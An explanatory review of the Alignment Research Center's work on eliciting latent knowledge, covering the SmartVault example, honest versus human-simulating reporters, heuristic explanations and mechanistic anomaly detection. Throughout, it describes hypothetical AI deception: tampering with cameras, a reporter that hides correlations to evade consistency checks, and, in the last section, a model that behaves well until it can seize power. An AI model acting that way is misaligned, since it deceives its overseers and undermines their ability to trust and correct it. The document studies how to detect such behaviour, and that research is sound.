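# ARC's plan to elicit latent knowledge by explaining model behavior

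## The problem ARC set itself and how it tests solutions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when people can't check the report. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what their operators intend, described the problem in December 2021 but had no solution it found satisfactory. Within a year, ARC was putting nearly all its effort into one approach, which is to explain mathematically why a model produces an output and then check whether a new output arises for the same reason. ARC arrived at this approach by proposing simpler methods and working out how each could fail.

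### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The AI that runs it relies on a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of what the camera will show next. The AI searches over many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera might produce footage that looks just as good as one that foils a thief.

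Extra cameras help only up to a point. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu described an extreme case in which an AI has corrupted every instrument. The last living person could sit in a box with access to every sensor humans ever made and still not know whether everyone else was dead.

The predictor, however, must somehow represent the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict the footage correctly once the camera had stopped showing the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

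The natural way to train a reporter is to use situations simple enough for people to be confident about what happened, reward correct answers, and hope that the honesty carries over to harder situations. To see what can go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human observer both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The two nets differ. The predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while the person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

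Training could produce a reporter called the direct translator, which looks up where the predictor places the diamond, converts that into the person's categories and answers accordingly. Training could also produce the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and answers with that.

ARC chose training questions on which the person's beliefs match the truth, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers and earn the same training score. Any mistake in the human labels favors the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake, while the direct translator loses points for being right. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account of the problem, likens the outcome to a coin flip when the labels are flawless. The two reporters give different answers only later, for instance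 when the SmartVault corrupts the camera's memory through a quirk of transistors that no human knows about. The direct translator then reports a theft, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

### Builder and breaker

ARC tests proposals on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. A round goes as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, that is, a way the predictor and the human might reason under which the strategy could fail.
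3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may contest the scenario, pressing for detail until it contradicts itself or until it turns out that training would find the good reporter after all.

Whoever loses the argument must try again, the breaker with a new test case or the builder with a new strategy. Researchers can play both parts, and *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends treating the game as cooperative because the players share a goal in AI safety research.

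The breaker wins only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly false answer, and "knows" that the answer is false. For example, the model might correctly predict the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they set the matter aside because every strategy they had considered failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

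Earlier in 2021, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had described the same method in *My research methodology*. He thinks of an algorithm, thinks of a plausible story in which it leads to disaster, and repeats. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how he decides that a failure story is good enough to send him back to designing algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise. Some stories do turn out to be implausible. In one, an AI models the world atom by atom, but Christiano noticed that a computer cannot run a fully detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He then found that a milder version, in which the AI uses lower-level or stranger concepts than people do, caused the same problem.

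When a strategy's success depends on an unknown fact about how models generalize, ARC lets the breaker choose the fact. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for this. A method that works on human-level AI might break soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another. Worst-case work is also quick, because thinking of a way for an algorithm to fail takes much less time than measuring how it behaves in practice. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and he expected even a failed search to turn up simple hard cases that show what makes alignment difficult.

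Many readers have objected to the method because real neural networks do not perform tidy inference on a Bayes net. Christiano replies that powerful models will probably do something like it, among much else, and that he has yet to see an alignment technique that needs messiness in order to work. This seems right, but it only justifies rejecting a strategy that fails in the tidy case. It gives little reason to trust one that passes, and Christiano himself would then move on to messier cases. The method also discards a good deal that might be useful. When Christiano and colleagues describe what they would do if they were handed a powerful AI at short notice, they include several of the strategies they have just rejected. They would train many reporters in different ways and take the alarm seriously if any one of them reported tampering.

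### An exchange that ends in a question about reasons

The builder first responds to the human simulator by proposing better data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results truthfully. The breaker responds with a reporter that makes the best inferences possible using human concepts. It would catch every trick a human operator could devise but miss those that depend on concepts humans lack. AI assistants could teach people new concepts, but ordinary training may acquire knowledge far more efficiently than any process that also explains it to people, and ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the unsafe system. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data alone would not be enough, and that training must also penalize some property of the reporter itself.

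One such penalty is for inconsistency. A human simulator judges each situation separately, so its answers may look odd when compared. Suppose that a harmless-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as repeated access to one place in memory, is the first step in corrupting the camera. When the feature is present, the predictor assigns tampering a 49% chance, while the human, who does not see the connection, assigns it 1%. The chance that the vault actually stops the thief is 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time, while the human would have expected 2%.

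Across many such situations, the direct translator treats tampering and a successful defense as independent, and reports both together in about 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.5%, of cases. The human simulator reasons from the footage. Whenever the diamond looks safe, it infers that either the defense worked or somebody tampered, with equal odds, and that one explanation makes the other unnecessary. It therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases, a safe diamond in 25%, and both in only 0.5%, although independence would give 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. This shortfall distinguishes it from the direct translator, so a penalty on such patterns would favor the direct translator.

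The breaker's next reporter is a human simulator that hides the correlations that would give it away. It shifts its answers in the opposite direction and leaves the footage unchanged. To choose the right direction, it needs information about where the human's picture of the world is wrong. Learning this from the predictor could take as much computation as honest translation, in which case cheating would bring no advantage. But a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human's net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could expose many of the human's errors with trivial computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still make honesty require much less computation than cheating.

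In an appendix, ARC asks why the answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. Suppose that one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond's presence at minute 10, another represents its presence at minute 11, and a strong connection links the two. The direct translator's answers then agree because it reads off a relationship already in the predictor, whereas the human simulator's agree because it searches for a coherent explanation of the footage. Even the careful cheat differs from the direct translator, since explaining its consistency would require mentioning its calculations about what the training process checks.

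Christiano and colleagues sketched a few ways to use this difference. Training could favor reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation, or one that runs through the predictor more than through the reporter. Another option was to compare how likely such an explanation would be for a reporter that correctly matched the two pictures of the world with how likely it would be for a reporter picked at random. They admitted that they could not say what a "reason" was, but wrote that this was probably the approach that excited them most.

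### How one candidate became the program

Christiano reported in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, posted on 25 November 2022, that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had come to focus "almost entirely" on reasons for consistency over the previous year. In 2021 ARC had sought to explain the agreement among a reporter's answers, but by late 2022 it sought to explain a regularity in the predictor's own output, such as the diamond staying visible from frame to frame. ARC would look for a heuristic explanation (an account weaker than a proof) of that regularity, and then check whether the diamond looks safe in a new case for the usual reason. In a separate post, ARC tried the idea on gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world.

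With this change, nobody trains a reporter to match human answers, so no reporter can learn to imitate human beliefs as the human simulator did. But ARC now needs a set of training cases in which the diamond looks safe only because it is safe. Xu told Filan that ARC wants to assume it has such a set, and acknowledged that one could argue about whether the assumption is reasonable.

Christiano was more confident in the intuition behind the plan than in the plan itself. He wrote that an honest reporter seems "deeply connected to the reasons for certain regularities on the training distribution". In the vault example, an honest reporter should report that the diamond is there, and the diamond's presence is also why the predicted views from different cameras agree. He expected ARC to stay interested in explanations even if the check for unusual causes proved unworkable. If nobody could find explanations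 for the behavior that matters, he thought this might be a problem for ELK in general, not just for ARC's approach.

### The dispute over the method

By 2024 a large research agenda rested on the hope for such explanations, and Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to the study of neural networks from mathematics, objected to the way ARC was building it. Vaintrob thinks useful theory has seldom come from an ambitious scheme whose authors patch it each time somebody finds a counterexample. Vaintrob's preferred example is the physics of fields and materials, where Lev Landau and others started from the observation that some quite different physical systems behave alike, then worked out which class of systems allows the simplification. Vaintrob thinks they would have achieved little if they had tried to analyze magnet-like systems in general, without working up from real ones. Vaintrob allowed that mathematics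 has exceptions, such as Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman.

The same objection applies to the worst-case rule. A breaker tends to suppose that further training could make any assumption about real models false. That is fair when the assumption is that some quantity is exactly zero. But many productive assumptions in physics still hold after a small disturbance of the system, and a theory that relies on them can be robust without covering every conceivable case.

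Jacob Hilton of ARC had defended the worst-case approach earlier in the same exchange, though Hilton considers empirical work more promising overall. Hilton worries that empirical methods may all come to depend on related facts about present models, and would then fail together if those facts stopped holding. Since far more people already work empirically, Hilton sees a case for some to work in a way that does not depend on such facts.

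This is a good argument for having someone do worst-case theory, but it mostly doesn't answer Vaintrob's complaint about how good theory comes about. Christiano's method does allow the kind of assumption Vaintrob wants, since when every algorithm seems bound to fail, he may add an assumption about the world and discard the failure stories that violate it. But he finds the assumption by studying those stories, while Vaintrob would look for it in trained networks. The round about consistency depended on whether a cheating reporter could find an intermediate model of the world that took little compute. That is partly a question about what networks learn, and the rules of the game let the breaker assume that the reporter could find one.

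## Defining why a model produces an output

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor outputs an hour of footage in which the diamond never moves. In ARC's post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano gave two explanations for this, which he called teleological and mechanistic. The teleological explanation is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, where diamonds stay put. The mechanistic explanation shows how these particular weights, run on this range of inputs, produce such a specific pattern of pixels, without referring to where the model came from. Since training affects the output only through the weights, Christiano thought it should be possible to explain any behavior without mentioning training.

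ELK requires the mechanistic explanation. If a thief hacks the camera to show an untouched diamond, a model trained to match the footage will predict an untouched diamond. The teleological answer is therefore the same whether or not the diamond is safe. The mechanistic answers should differ, because the prediction depends on the model's representation of the diamond when the diamond is safe and on its representation of the hack when the camera has been hacked. Mechanistic answers also differ between models. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist, while a more complex one might simulate light reflecting off stable arrangements of atoms, so that the diamond's persistence follows only indirectly from the physics.

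### Why ARC does not ask for proof

The strictest mechanistic explanation would be a proof that the weights produce the pattern. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others attempted such proofs for a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) trained to find the largest of several numbers. They proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long, while a one-line proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave tighter bounds for their length. This fits the common feeling among mathematicians that short proofs are the illuminating ones.

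However, the best available bound got looser as the proofs got shorter. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) attributes this to error terms. A proof must account for every possible interaction between parts of the network, even those unrelated to the behavior, and assume the worst about each. ARC concluded that provable guarantees are unrealistic for large networks.

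The underlying difficulty is proving an absence of structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, but that is the obvious guess because nobody knows of a reason for any other figure. People who study neural networks by hand reason the same way. If one curve-detecting neuron feeds another, they assume no third neuron cancels the signal unless somebody finds one.

ARC wants to make this reasoning precise enough for a machine to carry out. A heuristic explanation assumes that a computation has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and gives a best guess that can be revised. When ARC wrote one for the transformer, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did, although such estimates carry no guarantee. Christiano also thought that causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research, might supply a usable notion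 of explanation, but he expected it to meet similar difficulties. Causal scrubbing tests an account of a network by swapping internal values that the account treats as interchangeable.

### Presuming independence

When two quantities X and Y have no known relation, the natural guess is that the average of their product equals the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) base heuristic explanations on this guess in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it earlier.

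The first example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with all the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same initial estimate for pairs x and x + 1, but one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Until someone notices this, the method assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs, because its probabilities account for bad luck but not for the possibility that someone has missed a relation.

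A small circuit shows how a new argument changes an estimate. Let x1, x2 and x3 be fair random bits, let a = x1 AND x2, and let b = x2 AND x3. Each of a and b is true with probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the probability that a AND b is true. Then someone points out that x2 feeds both gates. The estimate should increase by the covariance of a and b, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

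For bits, AND is just multiplication, which makes the covariance easy to follow through the circuit. The variance of x2 is 1/4. Multiplying x2 by x1, which averages 1/2, gives a covariance of 1/8 between a and x2. Multiplying by x3, which also averages 1/2, gives a covariance of 1/16 between a and b. Adding this to the earlier estimate of 1/16 gives 1/8, which is exact because a and b are both true only when all three bits are 1. The shared input explains the extra 1/16, which would vanish if each gate had its own separate bit in place of x2.

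Running the circuit a few thousand times would also give about 1/8, but Christiano and colleagues would not call that an explanation. Sampling would work just as well on a circuit scrambled beyond recognition, so it cannot depend on finding the shared input. They want explanations that work forward from a computation's definition to its behavior, though they admit that they cannot formally define how these differ from sampling.

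### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation generalizes the circuit calculation, and ARC later returned to the method for large random networks. The simplest version carries only averages forward, gate by gate. The next version also carries covariances, and computes the average of a product of two quantities as the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance of that product with any other quantity depends on how three quantities vary together, which this version doesn't track. It therefore assumes that the quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve, which is fully determined by averages and covariances.

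The full version also tracks higher cumulants. The average is the first cumulant and the covariance is the second. Each higher cumulant measures the part of a relation among several quantities that smaller groups of them do not account for. Untracked cumulants count as zero. An argument here is a list of cumulants to track, and adding to the list is how an estimate gets overturned. For the circuit above, the additions would be the variance of x2, the covariance of x2 with a, and the covariance of a with b.

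Christiano and colleagues report, without giving figures, that tracking more cumulants usually improves the estimates. But the method can also give impossible results. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, that X and Y have covariance 0.9, that Y and Z do too, and that the method has not tracked the covariance of X and Z. Setting that covariance to zero gives −1.2 as the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², but the average of a square cannot be negative. A better guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because X and Z both follow Y closely, and this changes the answer to 0.42. Zero is therefore a poor default when the tracked covariances suggest a relation. This repair takes a manageable amount of computation for covariances, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for higher cumulants that avoids an exponential increase in computation. Rounding negative answers up to zero would discard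 the information that produced them.

### Finding a glider without knowing what it is

Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) applies the idea to a case closer to the vault. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Scientists who do not know the rules use sensors to watch two cells, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect something travels from A to B. They train a model that reproduces the readings, and Christiano supposes that it works by filling a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and then running the rules.

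The crudest explanation treats every cell as independent at every step. This makes the two sensors independent too, so it can't explain the excess. A better explanation is that the five cells of a glider appear by chance at a given place, with probability of about 0.004%, the path ahead is probably clear, and the rules then carry the glider over A and, 100 steps later, over B. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, which is the right order of magnitude, though the estimate ignores every glider formed after the start.

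By looking for the reason behind a correlation, the scientists have found the object responsible without being given a labeled example of one. The next time A and B fire in sequence, a program can check whether the five cells appeared and whether anything got in their way. The scientists do not have to understand any of this. Ramana Kumar, another alignment researcher, asked whether the scientists need to learn how the Game of Life works. Christiano replied that the scientists know how their model computes but not what its parts stand for, and that they could follow the argument but do not need to.

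In the vault example, the agreement among the predicted camera views corresponds to the correlation between the two sensors. An explanation of that agreement should involve whatever represents the diamond in the model. ARC could then locate "the diamond is safe" in the model without knowing beforehand how the model represents diamonds or needing a person who shares its concepts.

The example also shows a weakness, because the argument covers how gliders form as well as how they travel. If a "glider gun", a pattern that emits one glider after another, sends a glider past both sensors, the check might reject it because it did not form by chance at the start. The scientists would then have a detector of anything unusual instead of the glider detector they wanted. Christiano hoped to single out the glider as the latest common cause of the two firings, but was not sure that this would work. He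 also supplied the argument himself, for a model whose workings he had stipulated.

### Measuring an explanation

Christiano and colleagues accept that checking every input explains any behavior, but they consider it a bad explanation. Each step of the check comes out right for no apparent reason, so the behavior is as mysterious as before. ARC's 2024 post develops this idea into a measure called surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, the surprise in the explanation (how many things in it just happened to work out) and the surprise that remains in the behavior given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

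The post illustrates this with a circuit whose eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half. A final gate combines the two halves, and the output is always TRUE. There are 256 possible combinations of input values, and without an explanation, each TRUE output carries one bit of surprise.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise left over (bits) | Total (bits) |
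|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so using one bit to note that the gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise. The explanation is complete in the last row, which includes the fact that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE. The best explanation here is a proof, but the best explanation isn't always a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input and is designed to have no usable pattern, ARC expects that nobody could do better than to treat the output as random.

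The measure gives a sensible answer to an old puzzle about networks that memorize facts: a lookup table is a good enough explanation of such a network if no other explanation has lower total surprise. But the third row of the table suggests a difficulty for ARC's hope of finding explanations by gradient descent, the method of small successive improvements that also trains networks. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates is a necessary step toward the full explanation, yet it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so the total would provide little guidance toward that step. The bits are also easy to count in this example, because each observation settles a choice between two options, such as AND or OR, and so counts as one bit. ARC describes the method as informal, with many details missing, and it is unclear how many bits each observation should count as for a trained network.

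### The attempt to state formal requirements

ARC has also tried to define heuristic explanations by listing the properties a good estimator must have. An estimator G is a program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). The 2022 paper lists six properties. G should estimate constants correctly, estimate a sum as the sum of its terms' estimates, and respect proofs, so that a proof that Y is at least zero rules out a negative estimate. G should also presume independence, and its estimate should not change when irrelevant arguments are added or when arguments are repeated or reordered. ARC knew of no estimator with all six properties. Cumulant propagation does not respect proofs, since it can give a negative estimate for a square.

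Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information, each digit is estimated at 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78. Before seeing a proof, the estimator should not be able to predict which way the proof will move the estimate, because the estimate should already reflect any change it could predict.

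One way to write this down is "iterated estimation". For any smaller set of arguments Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, G's prediction of its estimate after receiving more arguments equals its current estimate. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that G also be unable to predict its error in estimating Y from its estimate of another quantity.

G could satisfy both properties without getting any better at estimating, by detecting when the input is a question about its own later estimate and returning its present one. The equation also contains G's own code, so it is of little help in finding G.

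Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that avoids self-reference and requires errors to average out over a known range of problems. They tested it on two problems. The first was estimating the average product of normally distributed quantities. They showed that computing an accurate linear estimator for this is as hard as counting problems that computer scientists think no fast algorithm can solve. The second was estimating the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries. The accurate estimator sometimes gave negative answers for matrices with only positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. They judged this version unlikely to succeed and left open whether any formal version of the principle would.

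### The dispute over independence

Vaintrob considered heuristic arguments a useful way to say which parts of a system one is treating as noise or as unrelated, but doubted that the best account of a neural network would grow out of a language of independence assumptions. Vaintrob compared the hope that it would to Stephen Wolfram's belief that all of physics will grow out of cellular automata (grids like the Game of Life), and expected networks to depend on special features of the world and of learning, such as rough symmetries or behavior that separates by scale. Vaintrob also asked for something concrete, since nobody at ARC had proposed which independence assumption describes how image networks reproduce the random texture of a cat's fur.

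In reply, Hilton defended some of ARC's commitments more firmly than others. Hilton was comfortable insisting on mathematical explanations over verbal stories, and thought a measure like surprise accounting was promising. Hilton called independence "a reasonable best guess" that ARC should not be too wedded to. Hilton thought requirements like those in the 2022 and 2024 papers were probably too specific, and conceded that ARC had focused on them too much. The 2024 paper mostly reported work from 2023, and ARC had since been moving toward less specific assumptions.

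Vaintrob later withdrew a different part of the criticism. After about three months at ARC, Vaintrob was convinced that its plan to join proof and statistical estimation in one system confused two separate subjects. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed Vaintrob's mind by drawing attention to the no-coincidence principle, ARC's conjecture that every striking regularity in a computation has an explanation. A circuit might always output 0 because of a theorem, for instance if its last step outputs 0 whenever the Riemann hypothesis holds over some range. Outputting 1 slightly too often might instead have a statistical explanation, such as a surplus of OR gates near the end. A theory that explains such regularities would have to cover both kinds of reason.

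Vaintrob granted that ARC was asking a real question, but not that presuming independence was the way to answer it. Vaintrob still thought ARC gave too much attention to logic and cryptography and too little to experiments on particular systems, and did not yet have results exciting enough to show that the approach was productive.

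## Checking whether a new output has the usual cause

If ARC could find a heuristic explanation of why the SmartVault's predictor shows the diamond staying put, it planned to use that explanation for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that has a different internal cause than in training. Ordinary anomaly detection compares measurements. In the interview with Filan, Mark Xu gave the example of a factory that discards any widget whose measurements are too far from the average. This method would miss faked footage of the vault, because the footage looks normal. Xu also would not want an alarm just because an input is unfamiliar, such as when a network that learned to add small numbers uses the same algorithm to add larger ones.

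In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on the method, Christiano imagines a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage is the same, but the usual explanation, that light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, does not apply during the swap. Christiano thinks this holds even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Diamonds normally persist because small disturbances do not rearrange their atoms, but the theft is a huge disturbance that the robber has planned so that it leaves no trace.

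### The procedure

An explanation of a real network would contain many mechanisms, and nobody would know which of them to trust. Tampering might be among them even if the training data contained no examples of it, because it could still have had a small probability of occurring during training. Christiano's procedure relies on that probability being small.

1. Explain why the diamond so often looks safe on trusted data.
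2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of bad causes, such as tampering, in that data.
3. List the sub-explanations, each of which is a selection of some of the mechanisms, and keep every one that covers at least 1 − ε of the effect.
4. For a new input on which the diamond looks safe, work out how much of that result each remaining sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest figure is the score.

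The complete set of good mechanisms must be one of the sub-explanations left after the third step, so if all of these explain the new output, the good mechanisms do too. If even one does not, ARC treats the output as possible tampering and rejects the plan that led to it.

In an example with invented numbers, the diamond can look safe for three reasons. Because ε is 0.001, a sub-explanation is kept if it covers at least 99.9% of cases.

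| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of cases, vault A | Share of cases, vault B |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.90 | 0.9991 |
| Theft stopped | 0.0995 | 0.0004 |
| Tampering | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

In vault A, the sub-explanation that leaves out tampering still covers 0.9995 of cases, so it survives. Without stopped thefts, coverage falls to 0.9005, so every surviving sub-explanation includes them. If tampering produces a new output, the sub-explanation without tampering accounts for none of it, so the score is 0 and the check raises an alarm. If the AI stops a theft, every surviving sub-explanation accounts for the result and the output passes. Any ε between 0.0005 and 0.0995 would have worked as well.

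Thieves hardly ever visit vault B. An explanation that leaves out stopped thefts there still covers 0.9996 of cases, so the check flags a stopped theft just as it flags tampering. No other ε would help, because stopped thefts there are rarer than tampering, so any ε large enough to leave out tampering would also leave out stopped thefts.

The procedure also depends on what counts as a mechanism. Christiano wanted sub-explanations to resemble a choice of terms from a sum. If they could select individual cases, one of them could always omit the new case, and the check would flag everything. If the mechanisms are very finely divided, the check can flag even familiar situations. For example, if ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond on camera, a sub-explanation can omit any one of them. Christiano considered this problem mild, since ARC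 could choose a smaller ε or ask the AI for plans that draw on the usual mix of causes.

### When the AI should do something new

He took the false alarm in vault B more seriously. If the training data contains no robberies, the check may flag a clever new defense as readily as a hacked camera. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, thought important cases would typically be like this. For example, people might want an AI to find a safe cure for a cancer, and no past cure could serve as the normal reason for the patient's recovery.

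Christiano answered that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, but may *be* healthy for a new one. Xu described the same aim to Filan using a diamond, which should appear on camera because it is there, but may be there for any reason, however unusual. The check must therefore apply only to the part of the causal chain from the diamond to the camera.

Christiano saw no way to mark off that part with only one sensor, because nothing in a causal chain from a defense to the diamond to the camera singles out the diamond. He hoped that adding a second sensor would let him find the diamond as the point where the two sensors' causal chains meet, much as he had hoped to find the glider behind two correlated readings.

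Xu's version uses a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor reads "diamond" half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would read "diamond" 25% of the time. They actually do so 50% of the time, and the diamond's presence explains the difference. The repaired procedure looks for sub-explanations that account for nearly all of the sensors' agreement in training (Xu suggested 99.9%) and also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among these, it again takes the one that accounts for the least of the agreement on the new input.

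Suppose the AI in vault B stops a theft. A qualifying sub-explanation must include the link from the defense to the diamond's safety, because nothing else accounts for either reading. It must also include the link from the diamond to the sensors' agreement, which was responsible for nearly all the agreement in training. Together these links account for both sensors reading "diamond" at once, so the plan passes. If the AI tampers instead, the sub-explanation must include the effect on the camera and the effect on the scale. But it can leave out that the two effects occur together, because that almost never mattered in training. The sub-explanation then doesn't account for the agreement, so the check flags the plan.

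Xu conceded that it sounds absurd to explain each reading without explaining the pair. The idea makes more sense in cumulant propagation, where an argument can include an average and omit a covariance. Xu also gave an example with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, while the fourth and fifth each switch on one sensor. A search for the cheapest plan would select the last two. The repaired check should reject that plan and accept the wall, even though neither occurred in training.

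Filan pointed out that tampering can have a common cause too. If a capable AI wants both sensors to read "diamond", that goal explains both readings and their agreement. Xu replied that wanting a result does not guarantee it, so an explanation must also describe how the action affects each sensor. But Xu called this area confusing. Xu's reply seems to require a rule for how finely an explanation should divide up an action, which ARC did not have. Christiano thought the repair was plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but had "mostly put it on the backburner" until ARC knew more about how explanations would work.

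David Matolcsi, who had worked on the agenda at ARC, wrote in 2025 that the repair was still little more than an idea. He described a version that relies on half-finished tampering making the sensors disagree. If the AI honestly guards the diamond, deleting half of its actions may make the diamond disappear, but it disappears from every camera. If the AI has faked the footage, the same deletion may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal.

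Matolcsi gave two cases in which this would go wrong. In the first, an AI hires people to do the tampering. Deleting part of that plan might leave no tampering, so the cameras would still agree. In the second, an honest AI defends the cameras against a robber. Deleting half of the AI's actions would leave some cameras undefended and the footage inconsistent, so the check would flag the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this second problem and had no solution. Deleting parts of the explanation instead might avoid the first problem, but Matolcsi could not see how that would work either. An explanation of a successful defense relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and it is unclear what the cameras would show if that fact were deleted.

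Matolcsi also expected more false alarms than others at ARC did, perhaps one whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill. Neither side could test this because no working algorithm existed. As with the gliders, the argument for the two-sensor repair relies on small examples whose causes the researchers stipulated themselves.

### Catching a model that behaves well only in training

ARC hoped that the same check would help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to serve some other aim, then stops when it expects to succeed. Filan asked about an AI that always plans to cooperate until day 50 and then seize power. Suppose training covers days 1 to 40. In Xu's account, an explanation of the AI's good behavior has to include that the AI checks the date and that the check always had the same result in training. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation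 no longer applies. The operators would get a warning without having to know what the AI was about to do.

The same rule would flag an AI that sees the year 2024 for the first time. Xu therefore divided the problem in two. If new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, ARC can flag everything new. With a million trusted cases, false alarms should occur in about one in a million new cases, and people can inspect each one and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list. If the distribution changes, this no longer works, and ARC needs something like the two-sensor repair.

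Vikrant Varma, another commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post, objected that deceptive reasoning also produces the good behavior, so the normal explanation would already include it. Christiano replied that the model computes whether to tell the truth, and in training the answer is always yes. A sub-explanation can replace that answer with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain the training data, but it doesn't explain a lie.

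Matolcsi remained doubtful, because a scheming model might always act for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. Christiano's reply addresses this if the model's conclusion never varied in training. The reply is weaker against another of Matolcsi's points, that such a model may already have been doing small amounts of harm that nobody noticed. The conclusion would then have varied, and a sub-explanation that replaced it with a constant might no longer cover enough of the training data.

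ARC often worked on an easier problem, in which a slow model that people trust defines the right answer. A faster and possibly deceptive model learns to give the same answers, and the task is to detect when its answer differs without running the slow model. Matolcsi thought even this was impossible in the worst case. The slow model might play chess by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one relies on learned judgment. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi could not imagine matching parts of one computation to parts of the other to explain why they agree.

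Xu hoped that anomaly detection would solve both ELK and deceptive alignment, but told Filan that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing".

### Whether different causes can always be told apart

Ramana Kumar suggested that an explanation might still apply after the diamond was gone. A group of circuits might act like object permanence in training, then break down on a new input while still producing the same footage. Christiano answered that the check needs only one sub-explanation that covers the training data but fails on the new case. He asked for an example with no such sub-explanation, which he could not construct himself. The worst case would be two plainly different causes that no efficient test can tell apart.

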